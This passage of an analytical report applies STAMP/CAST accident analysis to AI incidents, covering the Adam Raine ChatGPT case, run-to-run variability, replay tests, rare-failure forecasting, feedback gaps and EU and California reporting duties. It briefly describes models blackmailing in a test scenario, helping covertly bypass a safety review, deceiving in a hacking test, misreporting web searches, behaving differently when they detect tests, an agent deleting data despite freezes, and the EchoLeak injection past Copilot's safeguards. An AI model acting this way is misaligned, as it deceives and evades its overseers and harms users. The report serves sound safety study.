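| December 2024 | ■■■ (2 to 3) | He mentions suicide | Model encourages him to tell someone he trusts, and returns to this in later chats |
| January and February 2025 | Not stated | A few dozen chats a day; OpenAI relaxes a written rule on self-harm | Policy team tests the new rule in long conversations first |
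| March 2025 | Not stated | Nearly four hours a day; he reports suicide attempts | Trained reviewer reads the recent chats and contacts someone who can reach him |
| April 1 to 11, 2025 | ■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■ (more than 20) | More than 300 chats a day | Software blocks dangerous answers and alerts a reviewer at once |

The early interventions take little effort and respect privacy, but at that stage almost nothing distinguishes the user from millions of others. By March the evidence is strong, but only an intrusive response is likely to be enough. This suggests a series of controls that become more intrusive as the state worsens, with a named person in charge of each. A list of events would draw attention to the last row, when the least time remains to intervene.

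A complete graph would have separate curves for time spent, signs of distress, contact with other people, and the share of replies that confirmed the user's beliefs. It would also mark every change to the model and its rules. The update that made GPT-4o notoriously flattering came out two weeks after Raine's death, so it cannot have contributed, but the previous update, released in late March, might have.

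Edelson PC alleges that in February OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content, told the model to "take extra care in risky situations" instead, and that Raine's use then rose sharply. The rule change may not have caused the increase, because a written rule may take months to affect a model's behavior and his use was already growing. The earlier policy of refusing to discuss self-harm could also do harm, because a refusal can leave a person in distress with nobody to talk to. An investigator would ask what evidence OpenAI had that continuing the conversation was safer than refusing.

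OpenAI has since added controls outside the chat. Since September 2025, parents have been able to receive safety notifications about their teenagers, and in February 2026 the company announced a similar feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. Both features add someone in the user's life to the control structure. But parents have to set up their controls first, and those who think of ChatGPT as a homework tool have little reason to. Mathias Habib's father said his family had not been worried.

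A defender of CAST could reply that none of this requires a new theory. STAMP already defines a hazard as a state, and Leveson describes accidents as the result of systems drifting toward higher risk while their controls weaken. On this view, analysts need to change only the first step, replacing the event list with a graph when a short series of events can't describe what happened.

This reply is mostly right, and nothing in the Raine case contradicts STAMP, but changing only the first step would not be enough. CAST's usual table of controllers gives each one a single belief and a single context, which suits a flight crew during one takeoff. Over seven months, what ChatGPT had stored about Raine changed, and so did what his parents could see and what OpenAI's rules required. Each controller therefore needs a row for each period. The drift Leveson describes usually happens in an organization,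 where an audit might find it. In the Raine case it happened within one user's account, while OpenAI's averages for hundreds of millions of other people could have shown no problem.

### Separating the chatbot's effect from prior illness

No ruling on what caused either death had been reported by December 1, 2026. In February, the San Francisco court coordinated 12 cases, including Raine's and Shamblin's, and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. Judge Ethan Schulman now presides over the coordinated cases, which number 33. According to Focal News, the parties still dispute whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because the stricter rules of product liability would not apply to a service.

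The disagreement about Raine's history is narrower than it looks, because his parents' own complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. The remaining question is what ChatGPT added. A rising curve on the graph could mean that his growing use made him worse, that he used it more because he was getting worse, or both.

CAST avoids part of this problem because it treats prior illness as an unfavorable condition, like a storm for an aircraft. A product with hundreds of millions of users will reach people who are ill, so its safeguards have to work for them. An investigator can therefore find the controls inadequate without proving that better ones would have saved Raine. But the recommendations still depend on cause and effect, because improving the chatbot will not save anyone if it made no difference.

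Comparing plaintiffs shows only a little about the role of prior mental illness. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) states that Allan Brooks had no prior mental illness and alleges that ChatGPT drew him into delusions. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes another plaintiff, who already had bipolar disorder and alleges that ChatGPT made his delusions worse. If both accounts are right, prior illness is not necessary for harm but may increase the risk. However, people have no diagnosis before their first episode of mental illness, so Brooks's history does not rule out that he would have become ill anyway.

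Collecting more cases of this kind won't settle whether chatbots cause the harm. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) gathers dozens of reported harms, from self-harm to psychosis, but calls the collection "necessarily anecdotal" because nobody had monitored such harms systematically. Worldwide, roughly nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 63,000 of ChatGPT's 700 million users in August 2025 would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect, and many of them would have had troubling conversations with it.

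Better evidence would have to come from comparisons. OpenAI could replay parts of a consenting family's logs with memory on and off, and count how often the replies confirm a dangerous belief. This would measure only how memory affects the chatbot's replies. To measure how the chatbot affects people, the company could introduce a new safeguard, such as trusted contacts, to randomly chosen groups of users at different times, and let independent researchers compare how the groups fare. Nobody would have to receive a worse product than today's, and the comparison would include people who became ill but never sued.

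## Behavior that varies between runs, from repeated trials

Several earlier reconstructions suggest rerunning a model on the logged text and counting how often it misbehaves. This count estimates a propensity, which is how often a model behaves in a given way over repeated runs in a given kind of situation. A CAST analyst working with propensities has to state constraints differently and needs far more runs than most people expect.

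### Why the same request gives different answers

The most obvious reason is random choice. Software turns the model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities with a formula that includes a setting called the temperature, T:

probability ∝ e^(score / T)

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of an agent handling a refund dispute, where the next token determines the agent's next action. At a temperature of 1, the agent has a 64% chance of looking up the order, 20% of escalating the case, 14% of asking a question and 2% of denying the request. The chance of a denial falls to 0.1% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 8% at a temperature of 2. Software then picks an option using a stream of computed numbers that look random. If the stream restarts from the same starting value, called a seed, and nothing else has changed, the agent will make the same choice.

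On most servers, a model's answer to the same request can vary even at a temperature of 0, where the software always takes the top-scoring token. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that, at temperature 0, a model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

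The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so a chatbot's answer can depend on how many other people are using it. Usually the difference is too small to matter, but it can change which token the software picks when two are almost tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show a case in which one hardware setup put "know" almost six percentage points ahead of "have", and another put "have" ahead by a hundredth of a point. Every later token then depends on that choice. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the load on a server changed a model's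 answers to 33 of 1,319 math problems.

Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order of the additions for every batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did so, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. According to *Vosti* (2026), the serving programs vLLM and SGLang now offer similar modes, but exactness has slowed serving considerably. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request requiring exactness can cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%. Xin and colleagues found that the existing modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token, while their own system took only 1.04 to 1.17 times, a small enough delay that a company could plausibly leave the system on. After an incident, an exact rerun would help confirm that the log is complete and that the model is the same one. It would not show how often the behavior occurs, because it only repeats one random draw.

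The parts of the input that the user doesn't see, such as the system prompt and stored memories, may also have changed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed cannot keep a web page or a database row from changing. The developer may have replaced the model without changing the product's name. So an investigator who types the user's question into today's chatbot and gets a harmless answer has tried a different input once, possibly on a different model.

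### What clean tests rule out

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request at temperature 0, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

If each conversation fails independently with probability *p*, the expected number of failures in *N* conversations is *Np*, and the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is one in a million and *N* is one million, the expected number of failures is 1, but the probability of at least one failure is 63%.

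Investigators usually need to reason in the other direction. They have seen no failures in *n* tests and want to know how high *p* could still be. The probability of *n* clean tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so they look for the rate at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than this, the chance of seeing at least one failure in the tests would have been more than 95%.

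| Clean tests | Highest rate still plausible | Failures that rate would cause in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9.5 million |
| 20 | 14% | 1.4 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |

These figures are upper limits, so after 1,000 clean tests the real rate could be zero or as high as 0.3%. One clean rerun rules out almost nothing, since even a model that misbehaves in 90% of runs would pass it 10% of the time. An investigator needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of reproducing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

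### Where the arithmetic fails

The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of real conversations. If they are, the limit applies to the average *p*, even if *p* differs between conversations. But running one prompt 1,000 times gives a limit only for that prompt. Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer to one question about once in 7 million tries. When they reworded the question without changing its meaning, the estimate rose to about once in 700. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write the probability of at least one failure as 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), with a separate probability for each request. A few dangerous requests can account for nearly all of the risk, and a small test may include none of them. Someone attacking the system will look for those requests, so an average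 over ordinary users is a poor guide to the risk from injected instructions.

Failures may also depend on one another. In July 2026, once one of OpenAI's agents posted an idea on their message board, hundreds of others could follow it. Such clustering leaves the average number of failures the same but makes both quiet weeks and very bad weeks more common. It also makes tests less informative, because 1,000 tests made from slight variations on ten conversations may provide little more evidence than ten tests.

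The rate of a misbehavior can also change over time. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT for OpenAI. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing system prompts during those periods.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the grader recognizes every failure. If a grader catches only half of them, 1,000 tests with no detected failures are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6% instead of 0.3%. The model may also recognize that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish tests from real conversations, it classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of transcripts from real conversations. If a model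 behaves better when it detects a test, a limit calculated from such tests does not apply to real use.

### A constraint on a rate

Suppose the hotel chain requires that its agent never cancel a booking unless the guest wants it cancelled. Nobody can guarantee this if only the model enforces it, so the analyst should write two constraints. The first applies to the whole system and stays absolute, and the chain enforces it outside the model, for example by requiring the guest's confirmation code. The second applies to the model and requires that the agent attempt an unwanted cancellation in fewer than one in 10,000 requests to change dates. This second constraint can be checked because it specifies a situation, a behavior and a number, though the chain would need about 30,000 tests with no such attempt.

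The steps of CAST then need different questions:

| Step | Questions about a propensity |
|---|---|
| Assemble basic information | In what situation does the behavior occur? How did its rate change with each version of the model, prompt and tools? |
| Model the control structure | Who sets the acceptable rate, who can change the actual rate, and who measures it? |
| Analyze each component | What did each controller believe the rate was, and how many tests supported that belief? |
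| Find flaws in the whole structure | Did one team change the rate, or the number of conversations, without telling the team that tests? |
| Design improvements | What rate would show that the repair worked, and how many runs would it take to measure it? |

When a behavior varies between runs, the main question becomes which controls let its rate rise and why nobody measured that rate, rather than why the model gave a particular answer. OpenAI's sycophantic update is a good example, since OpenAI released it without a test for flattery.

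Sometimes failures become more frequent although the failure rate hasn't changed. Say the chain tests its agent on 1,000 date changes before launch and finds no unwanted cancellations, although the true rate is 0.1%. (An agent with that rate passes such a test 37% of the time.) At one hotel with 500 date changes a month, a guest loses a room about every two months, and the staff attribute it to confusion. The chain then introduces the agent everywhere, and at 50,000 date changes a month, about 50 guests lose their rooms. Neither the model nor the prompt has changed, so the decision to examine is the one to expand the agent's use. Whoever approved it needed to know that the test results were consistent with up to 150 unwanted cancellations a month.

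### Replay tests

An investigator can run a replay test to find out what affects how often a behavior occurs. She takes the full text that the model received just before the harmful output, runs the same model on it many times, and counts how often the behavior recurs. She then changes one element, such as a sentence in the system prompt, repeats the runs, and compares the two rates.

Suppose the hotel's system prompt contains the sentence "Resolve every request in one step." With the logged text unchanged, the agent cancels the booking in 40 of 500 runs (8%). Without the sentence, it cancels in 10 of 500 (2%). The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 2.7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The sentence made the cancellation about four times as likely, but deleting it isn't enough, because the agent still cancels in 2% of runs. With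 only 20 runs of each version, the investigator could easily have missed the effect, since there is a 19% chance that 20 runs of the original prompt would include no cancellations.

The investigator should not count the original failure among the 500 runs, because she chose this conversation for having failed. The 8% also applies only to this conversation. To learn how often the agent does this to guests in general, she would have to sample other conversations. The test takes many more runs when the behavior is rare. To reliably tell a rate of one in 10,000 from one in 40,000, she would need more than 100,000 runs of each version.

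In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test. An AI investigator looks for odd behavior in a model's responses, tries five to 15 edits to the prompt, and measures how often the behavior occurs after each edit. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave a wrong description of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs. The code had two inputs named "max" and "min", which suggested a range that the arithmetic did not produce. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in one run of 30. In another case, a model helped covertly bypass a safety review, and the investigator traced this behavior to a line in the system prompt asking the model to be "direct, honest, and bold". Each investigation costs about one or two dollars.

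Karvonen and colleagues treat the measured rates as facts, but not the AI investigator's explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. A CAST analyst should do the same. Karvonen and colleagues also gave an AI agent three tools for reading a model's internal activity, and none of them helped it predict which edits would matter. This supports drawing the model as a single box for now and experimenting on its inputs.

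An investigator can also look for the point in a transcript where the harmful outcome became likely. *Thought Branches* (2025) did this for a fictional scenario in which models resort to blackmail, generating 100 new continuations from each sentence of the model's written reasoning. If the rate of the harmful outcome jumps after a particular sentence or tool result, the investigator knows where to make the next edit.

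Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on a world that has since changed. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a "mock" replay that gives the agent the recorded tool results again, so that only the model or prompt differs. This works until the agent makes a call that has no recorded result. Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the missing results. At first, a model asked to pick the real transcript from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood that day, examples of past tool results and read-only access to some services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. These methods require complete logs and a model that still exists. OpenAI had already deactivated the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

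### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

A product with hundreds of millions of users will produce failures too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. Researchers have recently tried three ways of estimating how often such failures occur.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, predict risk over many requests by extrapolating from the riskiest requests in a small test. For each request they estimate the probability *p* of a bad answer and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. For the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises, so they fit a line to the top ten scores and extend it. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk over 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Ten points are few for fitting a line, and the method assumes that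 future requests will resemble the tested ones.

Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives harmful answers by sampling from an unsafe copy that gives them far more often, then correcting for the difference. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. But the method requires access to the model's internals, so an outsider could not use it on ChatGPT. They also tested it only on single questions, where a harmful answer is easier to define than in a long conversation.

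Williams and colleagues took about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They used these replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with the rates measured after release. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast had the direction right 84% of the time. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test setup and the real product, and OpenAI has since reduced those differences. Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, however, the forecasts were on average no more accurate than assuming that the previous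 model's rates would continue.

This method will also usually miss the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. People without access to OpenAI's private data can use a version of the method. When Williams and colleagues replaced that data with WildChat, a public collection of older conversations, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for the private data.

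### Probability and the strength of controls

Counting how often a failure occurs seems to contradict STAMP, because Leveson defines risk by the strength of the controls and not by the probability of failure. She has seen that when engineers assess safety after most of the design work, finding a serious problem is so expensive that they are under pressure to produce a reassuring number instead. Her example is a British Nimrod aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. According to the accident report, the people assessing its safety had mainly tried to show that it was safe instead of looking for dangerous features in its design.

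Carlucci and colleagues considered using probabilities in their study of loss of control of AI but decided against it. Analysts have no established way to break such a loss into steps they can quantify, no catastrophic case has occurred that they could use to estimate a rate, and tests of AI systems' propensities are too immature to supply reliable inputs.

Another problem is that multiplying failure rates assumes the safeguards fail independently. In EchoLeak, the researchers at Aim wrote one email to get past all four of Copilot's safeguards. If each safeguard had stopped 99% of hostile emails, multiplying the failure rates would have given odds of one in 100 million that an email would pass them all.

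The case for using probability is that a language model differs from the software Leveson has in mind. An ordinary program does the same thing every time it is in the same state, so its failure rate mostly measures how often that state comes up. Chance is part of how a language model normally works, and anyone with access to the model can run it repeatedly and count the results. Counting is also the only way to establish how strong some controls are. The strength of a system prompt, for example, is how often the model complies with it. An analyst who doesn't measure this can only label the control "weak" or "strong" in the diagram by judgment, and readers may disagree. Even for whole accidents, numbers can be reasonable where good records exist. Carlucci and colleagues note that the organization SaferAI has modeled the misuse of AI for cyberattacks quantitatively, using a standard catalog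 of attack steps and decades of data.

Measured rates fit Leveson's definition as long as each one describes a particular control. The analyst can write "complied in 1,960 of 2,000 runs" beside the arrow from the system prompt to the model, along with the situation and the version tested. Her objection fully applies when someone combines such figures into a probability for the whole accident and treats a low result as proof of safety. At PocketOS, even a perfect estimate of how often the agent deletes the wrong volume would not have revealed that the hosting company deleted volumes immediately. A measured rate also holds only as long as the conditions under which it was measured stay the same.

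### When one event deserves its own analysis

A low failure rate does not explain why nothing outside the model stopped a failure from causing harm. When the loss is a death or something else that nobody can reverse, a company would be mistaken to dismiss the incident as the one failure in a million that it expected.

A single failure is weak evidence about the failure rate. If a company knows of exactly one failure in 10 million conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 400 million to one in 1.8 million, even if the company would have noticed any others. Investigators can still learn a lot about the controls from that failure, because it proves that a path from the model's output to the loss was open, and they can trace that path without statistics. They can also find out how the company learned of the failure. If a customer had to report it, the claim that it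 was the only one is doubtful.

A new kind of failure also deserves its own analysis, because investigators must describe a behavior before they can measure how often it occurs. Analyzing the first case provides the definition that later tests use to count further cases.

Analysts also need to examine the decisions of the people involved individually, because those decisions can't be rerun as a model can. For example, no number of reruns of OpenAI's April 2025 model would explain why the people who approved its launch set aside their testers' doubts.

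## Missing feedback to developers, from comparing the incidents

The people who approved OpenAI's April 2025 update had plenty of feedback, but most of it measured whether users liked the model. In other incidents, there was a warning, but nobody was responsible for acting on it. "Missing feedback" is too vague a finding for a CAST analysis because these gaps need different fixes.

### Four faults

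The hotel chain's booking agent can illustrate four ways in which feedback goes wrong:

- No signal: nobody compares the agent's cancellations with what guests asked for.
- Wrong measure: the chain tracks guests' ratings of the chat, but a guest gives her rating before she discovers that her room is gone.
- No owner: receptionists forward complaints to a shared mailbox that no employee has to read.
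- Too late: an employee reads the mailbox and can switch off the agent, but looks at it only once a month.

An analyst can tell these faults apart by asking four questions in order. Did any record of the problem exist? Would the record have looked different if the agent had been working properly? Was someone responsible for responding to it? Could that person have responded before the loss? The first question answered "no" shows which fault to repair first.

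The table applies these questions to the main incidents. Its last two columns are judgments, and another analyst could defend different ones.

| Incident | Signal that existed | Who received it | Time until action | What was missing | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Racist public posts | The public and Microsoft | About a day from launch to shutdown | Apparently, a check on what Tay had learned before it posted | Too late |
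| Air Canada, 2022 | A refund application, then a screenshot of the false answer | Refund staff | Three days from screenshot to reply; date of any correction unknown | Apparently, a routine comparison of the chatbot's answers with the policy | No signal |
| Adam Raine, 2024–25 | 377 flagged messages, according to the family's lawyers | Nobody, as far as is known | No known action outside the chat in about four months | A person assigned to respond | No owner |
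| EchoLeak, 2025 | Researchers' report of the flaw | Microsoft | About five months | Apparently, a team responsible for the whole path | No owner |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Testers' doubts and users' ratings | The people approving the launch | Three days from the start of the rollout to the first repair | A test for flattery | Wrong measure |
| Grok, July 2025 | Hateful public replies | X users and xAI staff | About 16 hours | A known rule for switching off the bot at once | Too late |
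| Replit, July 2025 | Lemkin's complaints that the agent ignored freezes | Lemkin's readers; Replit at an unknown time | Two or three days from the deletion to the announced fixes | Unknown, because Replit has not said what it had heard before | Unclear |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Another customer's loss through the same command | Railway's support staff | No change in the 11 days before PocketOS's loss | Apparently, a route from support staff to designers | No owner |
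| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Sightings in May and an alert on June 27 | An internal team, then on-call staff | About a week from the alert to the first repair | Someone to connect the reports and inform leaders | No owner |

Poor feedback recurs, but in most rows of the table a signal existed and was handled poorly. This pattern may be misleading, because an incident can appear in the table only if somebody eventually noticed it. The table will therefore undercount cases in which nobody collected any signal.

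The evidence is also thinner for the narrower claim that developers learn too little from the use of their models. The Air Canada, EchoLeak, Replit and PocketOS rows describe what operators or a hosting company knew. Anthropic trained the models in the Replit and PocketOS cases, but no public information shows what it heard about either loss. The other five rows involve three developers, but three of those rows are about OpenAI, and one of its incidents happened during testing.

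### Failures that stayed silent

Evidence about failures that go unnoticed for weeks has to come from inside a company or a project. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant, run by Wu, that searches notes, writes digests and sends messages through about 40 scheduled jobs, nine of which use language models. Wu wrote a postmortem for every failure between April 9 and June 2, 2026, that reached the live system and persisted while all automated indicators stayed green. The 22 failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the assistant's output caught about 70% of them, although the system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks by the end of the study.

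In one case, an invalid character broke a request, and the resulting error messages were passed to a model in place of news. The model invented a "Hugging Face platform crisis" and wrote an analysis of it (the real attack came later, in July), which the assistant sent out as a routine digest. In the 60-day failure, a backup could not reach its disk. The operating system was also blocking the diagnostic tools, and the software recorded their empty output as normal. In a third case, 67 checks ran empty commands for months and passed every time.

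One of Wu's failures does not fit the four faults well. An evening digest failed twice because a model provider's free quota had run out. The alert reached the right person in time, but three programs had each removed part of the explanation, leaving only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". So an analyst should also ask whether a warning contained enough information to act on.

Wu's percentages depend heavily on how the cases were chosen. The 22 failures were all silent, which excludes any that a test caught immediately, so tests could hardly have found any of them. The same problem affects an audit of the first 15 incidents, none of which the existing checks would have prevented. The checks that Wu added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of these from recurring, but this is an estimate by the people who wrote the checks. Wu classified the failures with Claude, which had also helped build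 the system and draft the paper, and no independent person checked the results. Wu also set aside half an hour a week to read the output as a user would, which few operators do. The study is still good evidence that a system can pass thousands of tests while failing for weeks.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, uses Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024 to compare incidents in generative AI services with those in other cloud services. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The AI services' monitors also raised more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%), and AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to bring under control.

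Only 14.5% of the most serious AI incidents involved bad output, and the rest involved slow service or failed deployments. Users often had to report the bad output themselves, because Microsoft had adapted many monitors from other kinds of service. But nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so some of the difference may be because they were new. Microsoft may have closed part of the gap since 2024.

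### Why signals do not come back

Several companies usually stand between a developer and the person harmed. PocketOS knew which bookings had disappeared, Railway knew which command had arrived, Cursor controlled the tool the agent was working in, and Anthropic had trained the model. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single party can see every sign of harm, and it found no widely used system for collecting near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares the problem to pesticides, which also pass through many parties. US authorities learn about pesticide injuries from farm workers, poison control centers, doctors, laboratories and hospitals, because none of these has complete information.

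Privacy limits what a developer can read even when it receives the data. Companies can remove names from conversations, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information anyway. A developer could keep only counts, such as how often a safeguard was triggered each day. Counts would show a sudden rise but not its cause, so an investigator would still need some of the conversations.

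Many harmed people never report anything. Wei and Heim found that not all developers offer a form for reporting harm, and that existing forms do not always record what harm occurred. To report a harm, people must also realize that the AI was responsible. A guest without a room will complain, but someone who quit a job on a flattering chatbot's advice may blame only bad luck. Some harmed people never used the product, such as the customers who arrived to collect cars from companies that relied on PocketOS.

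Open-weight models have no automatic channel for sending feedback to their developers. The developers publish the weights, which are the numbers that training produced, so anyone can run the model on their own computers. Conversations and complaints stay with whoever runs it, and the developer can't recall the copies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, suggests some substitutes, such as watching public forums and software repositories. But under the code's definition, monitoring ends when a model is no longer on offer, and downloaded copies can stay in use for years afterward.

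### When a company denies the problem

A company can also receive a signal and dispute it in public. Popchanovska and colleagues sorted reported responses to AI incidents into 32 types. They started from a list of risk controls compiled at MIT and added types it did not cover, including court action, compensation and denial. They draw denial on a STAMP control structure as a barrier that sits on the feedback path and delays correction. Denial or avoidance appeared in 3.3% to 4.4% of the classified entries in each database. The true share is probably higher, because a company's silence rarely leads to a news article. They count a defense made in court as legal action, so arguments like Air Canada's should also fall outside this share.

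Denial plausibly delays correction, but the study did not measure this, and one of its examples shows that a company can deny a problem and still correct it. In 2023, after a leak of users' conversations and payment details, Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT's use of Italians' data. OpenAI said it believed it was complying with the law, but it blocked access in Italy, remedied several of the violations and resumed the service that spring. Researchers could test the claim by comparing how long companies took from first complaint to repair when they publicly denied the problem and when they did not. They would need to account for the possibility that companies deny the problems that are hardest to fix.

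The labels also involve a good deal of judgment. When two people independently labelled 300 entries, only 66% of the labels assigned by either person were assigned by both. The language model's labels matched each person's more closely than the two people's labels matched each other.

### Reporting duties in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. The term covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. Article 73 requires companies that provide high-risk systems to report a disruption of infrastructure within two days, a death within ten and other harm within 15. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), this article has applied since August 2, 2026, but lawmakers have postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December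 2027 and August 2028. Some companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model report to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities.

Article 55 covers the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Their duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the article sets no deadline beyond "without undue delay".

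The code of practice, which developers may choose to sign, fills this gap. It uses the same deadlines as Article 73 and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. Each deadline runs from when a developer learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. Developers must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident and keep their records for at least five years. Because relevant information may be lost or overwritten before anyone knows there was an incident, the code also requires developers to collect it in advance.

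 The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53 and in force since January 2026, is narrower. A developer of frontier models has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The term covers four situations:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
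- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The last situation does not count if it arises in a test designed to provoke such behavior. A California State Assembly analysis describes a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

These rules give very different results when applied to the earlier incidents. A developer that suspected its chatbot had led to a death like Adam Raine's would have to report it within ten days under the EU's code, but probably not at all under SB 53. The attack on Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the code. Whether it would have to be reported under SB 53 could depend on whether OpenAI's hacking test was "designed" to provoke the deception that some agents used. The flattering GPT-4o update would have to be reported under the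 code only if someone could connect it to serious harm.

The duties also address the four faults unevenly:

| Duty | No signal | Wrong measure | No owner | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | A separate article requires monitoring | Not directly | The company must file a report | 2 to 15 days to report |
| AI Act and code, most capable models | Developers must monitor, but largely choose how | Partly, through access for outside evaluators | Developers must assign responsibility for risks at every level | 2 to 15 days to report |
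| SB 53 | Members of the public can report to the state | Not directly | The developer must file a report | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |

The code's requirement to assign responsibility is the most useful for these incidents, because in four of the nine nobody was responsible for the signal. Carlucci and colleagues also found that developers' public documents name nobody in charge of incident reporting, and the requirement is relevant to that gap too. The wrong-measure fault gets the least attention, so a developer could meet every deadline and still judge its updates by users' approval.

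The deadlines require a company to inform an authority, but not to repair its product by then. Grok's July failure was over in 16 hours, so a report could only have helped prevent the next one, depending on who read it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that reports in Europe go to different authorities and that nobody has to combine or publish them. California exempts its reports from public records requests, according to CalMatters (2025), and the state's first annual summary is due on January 1, 2027.

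The code calls for incident reports to include a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs and any safeguards that failed, but it does not explicitly call for them to identify who had received an earlier warning. Wu recommends that every report state how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. Recording both facts would take a sentence and make comparisons like the one above much easier.

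Wei and Heim warn that one reporting system rarely serves both learning and punishment, because people who fear a fine may keep quiet. In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, but NASA, which cannot punish them, runs the voluntary reporting system. Neither the EU nor California has set up a comparable system for near misses with AI. The code asks for data on near misses mainly when they relate to a serious incident.

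### The hindsight objection

A skeptic could object that missing feedback is too easy to find. After any loss, someone can name information that would have prevented it. STAMP almost guarantees the finding, because it includes absent, wrong and late feedback among the ways control fails. If every accident involves missing feedback, then missing feedback does not distinguish accidents from ordinary days. The comparison of the nine incidents is open to this objection because it started from known losses and worked back to earlier warnings.

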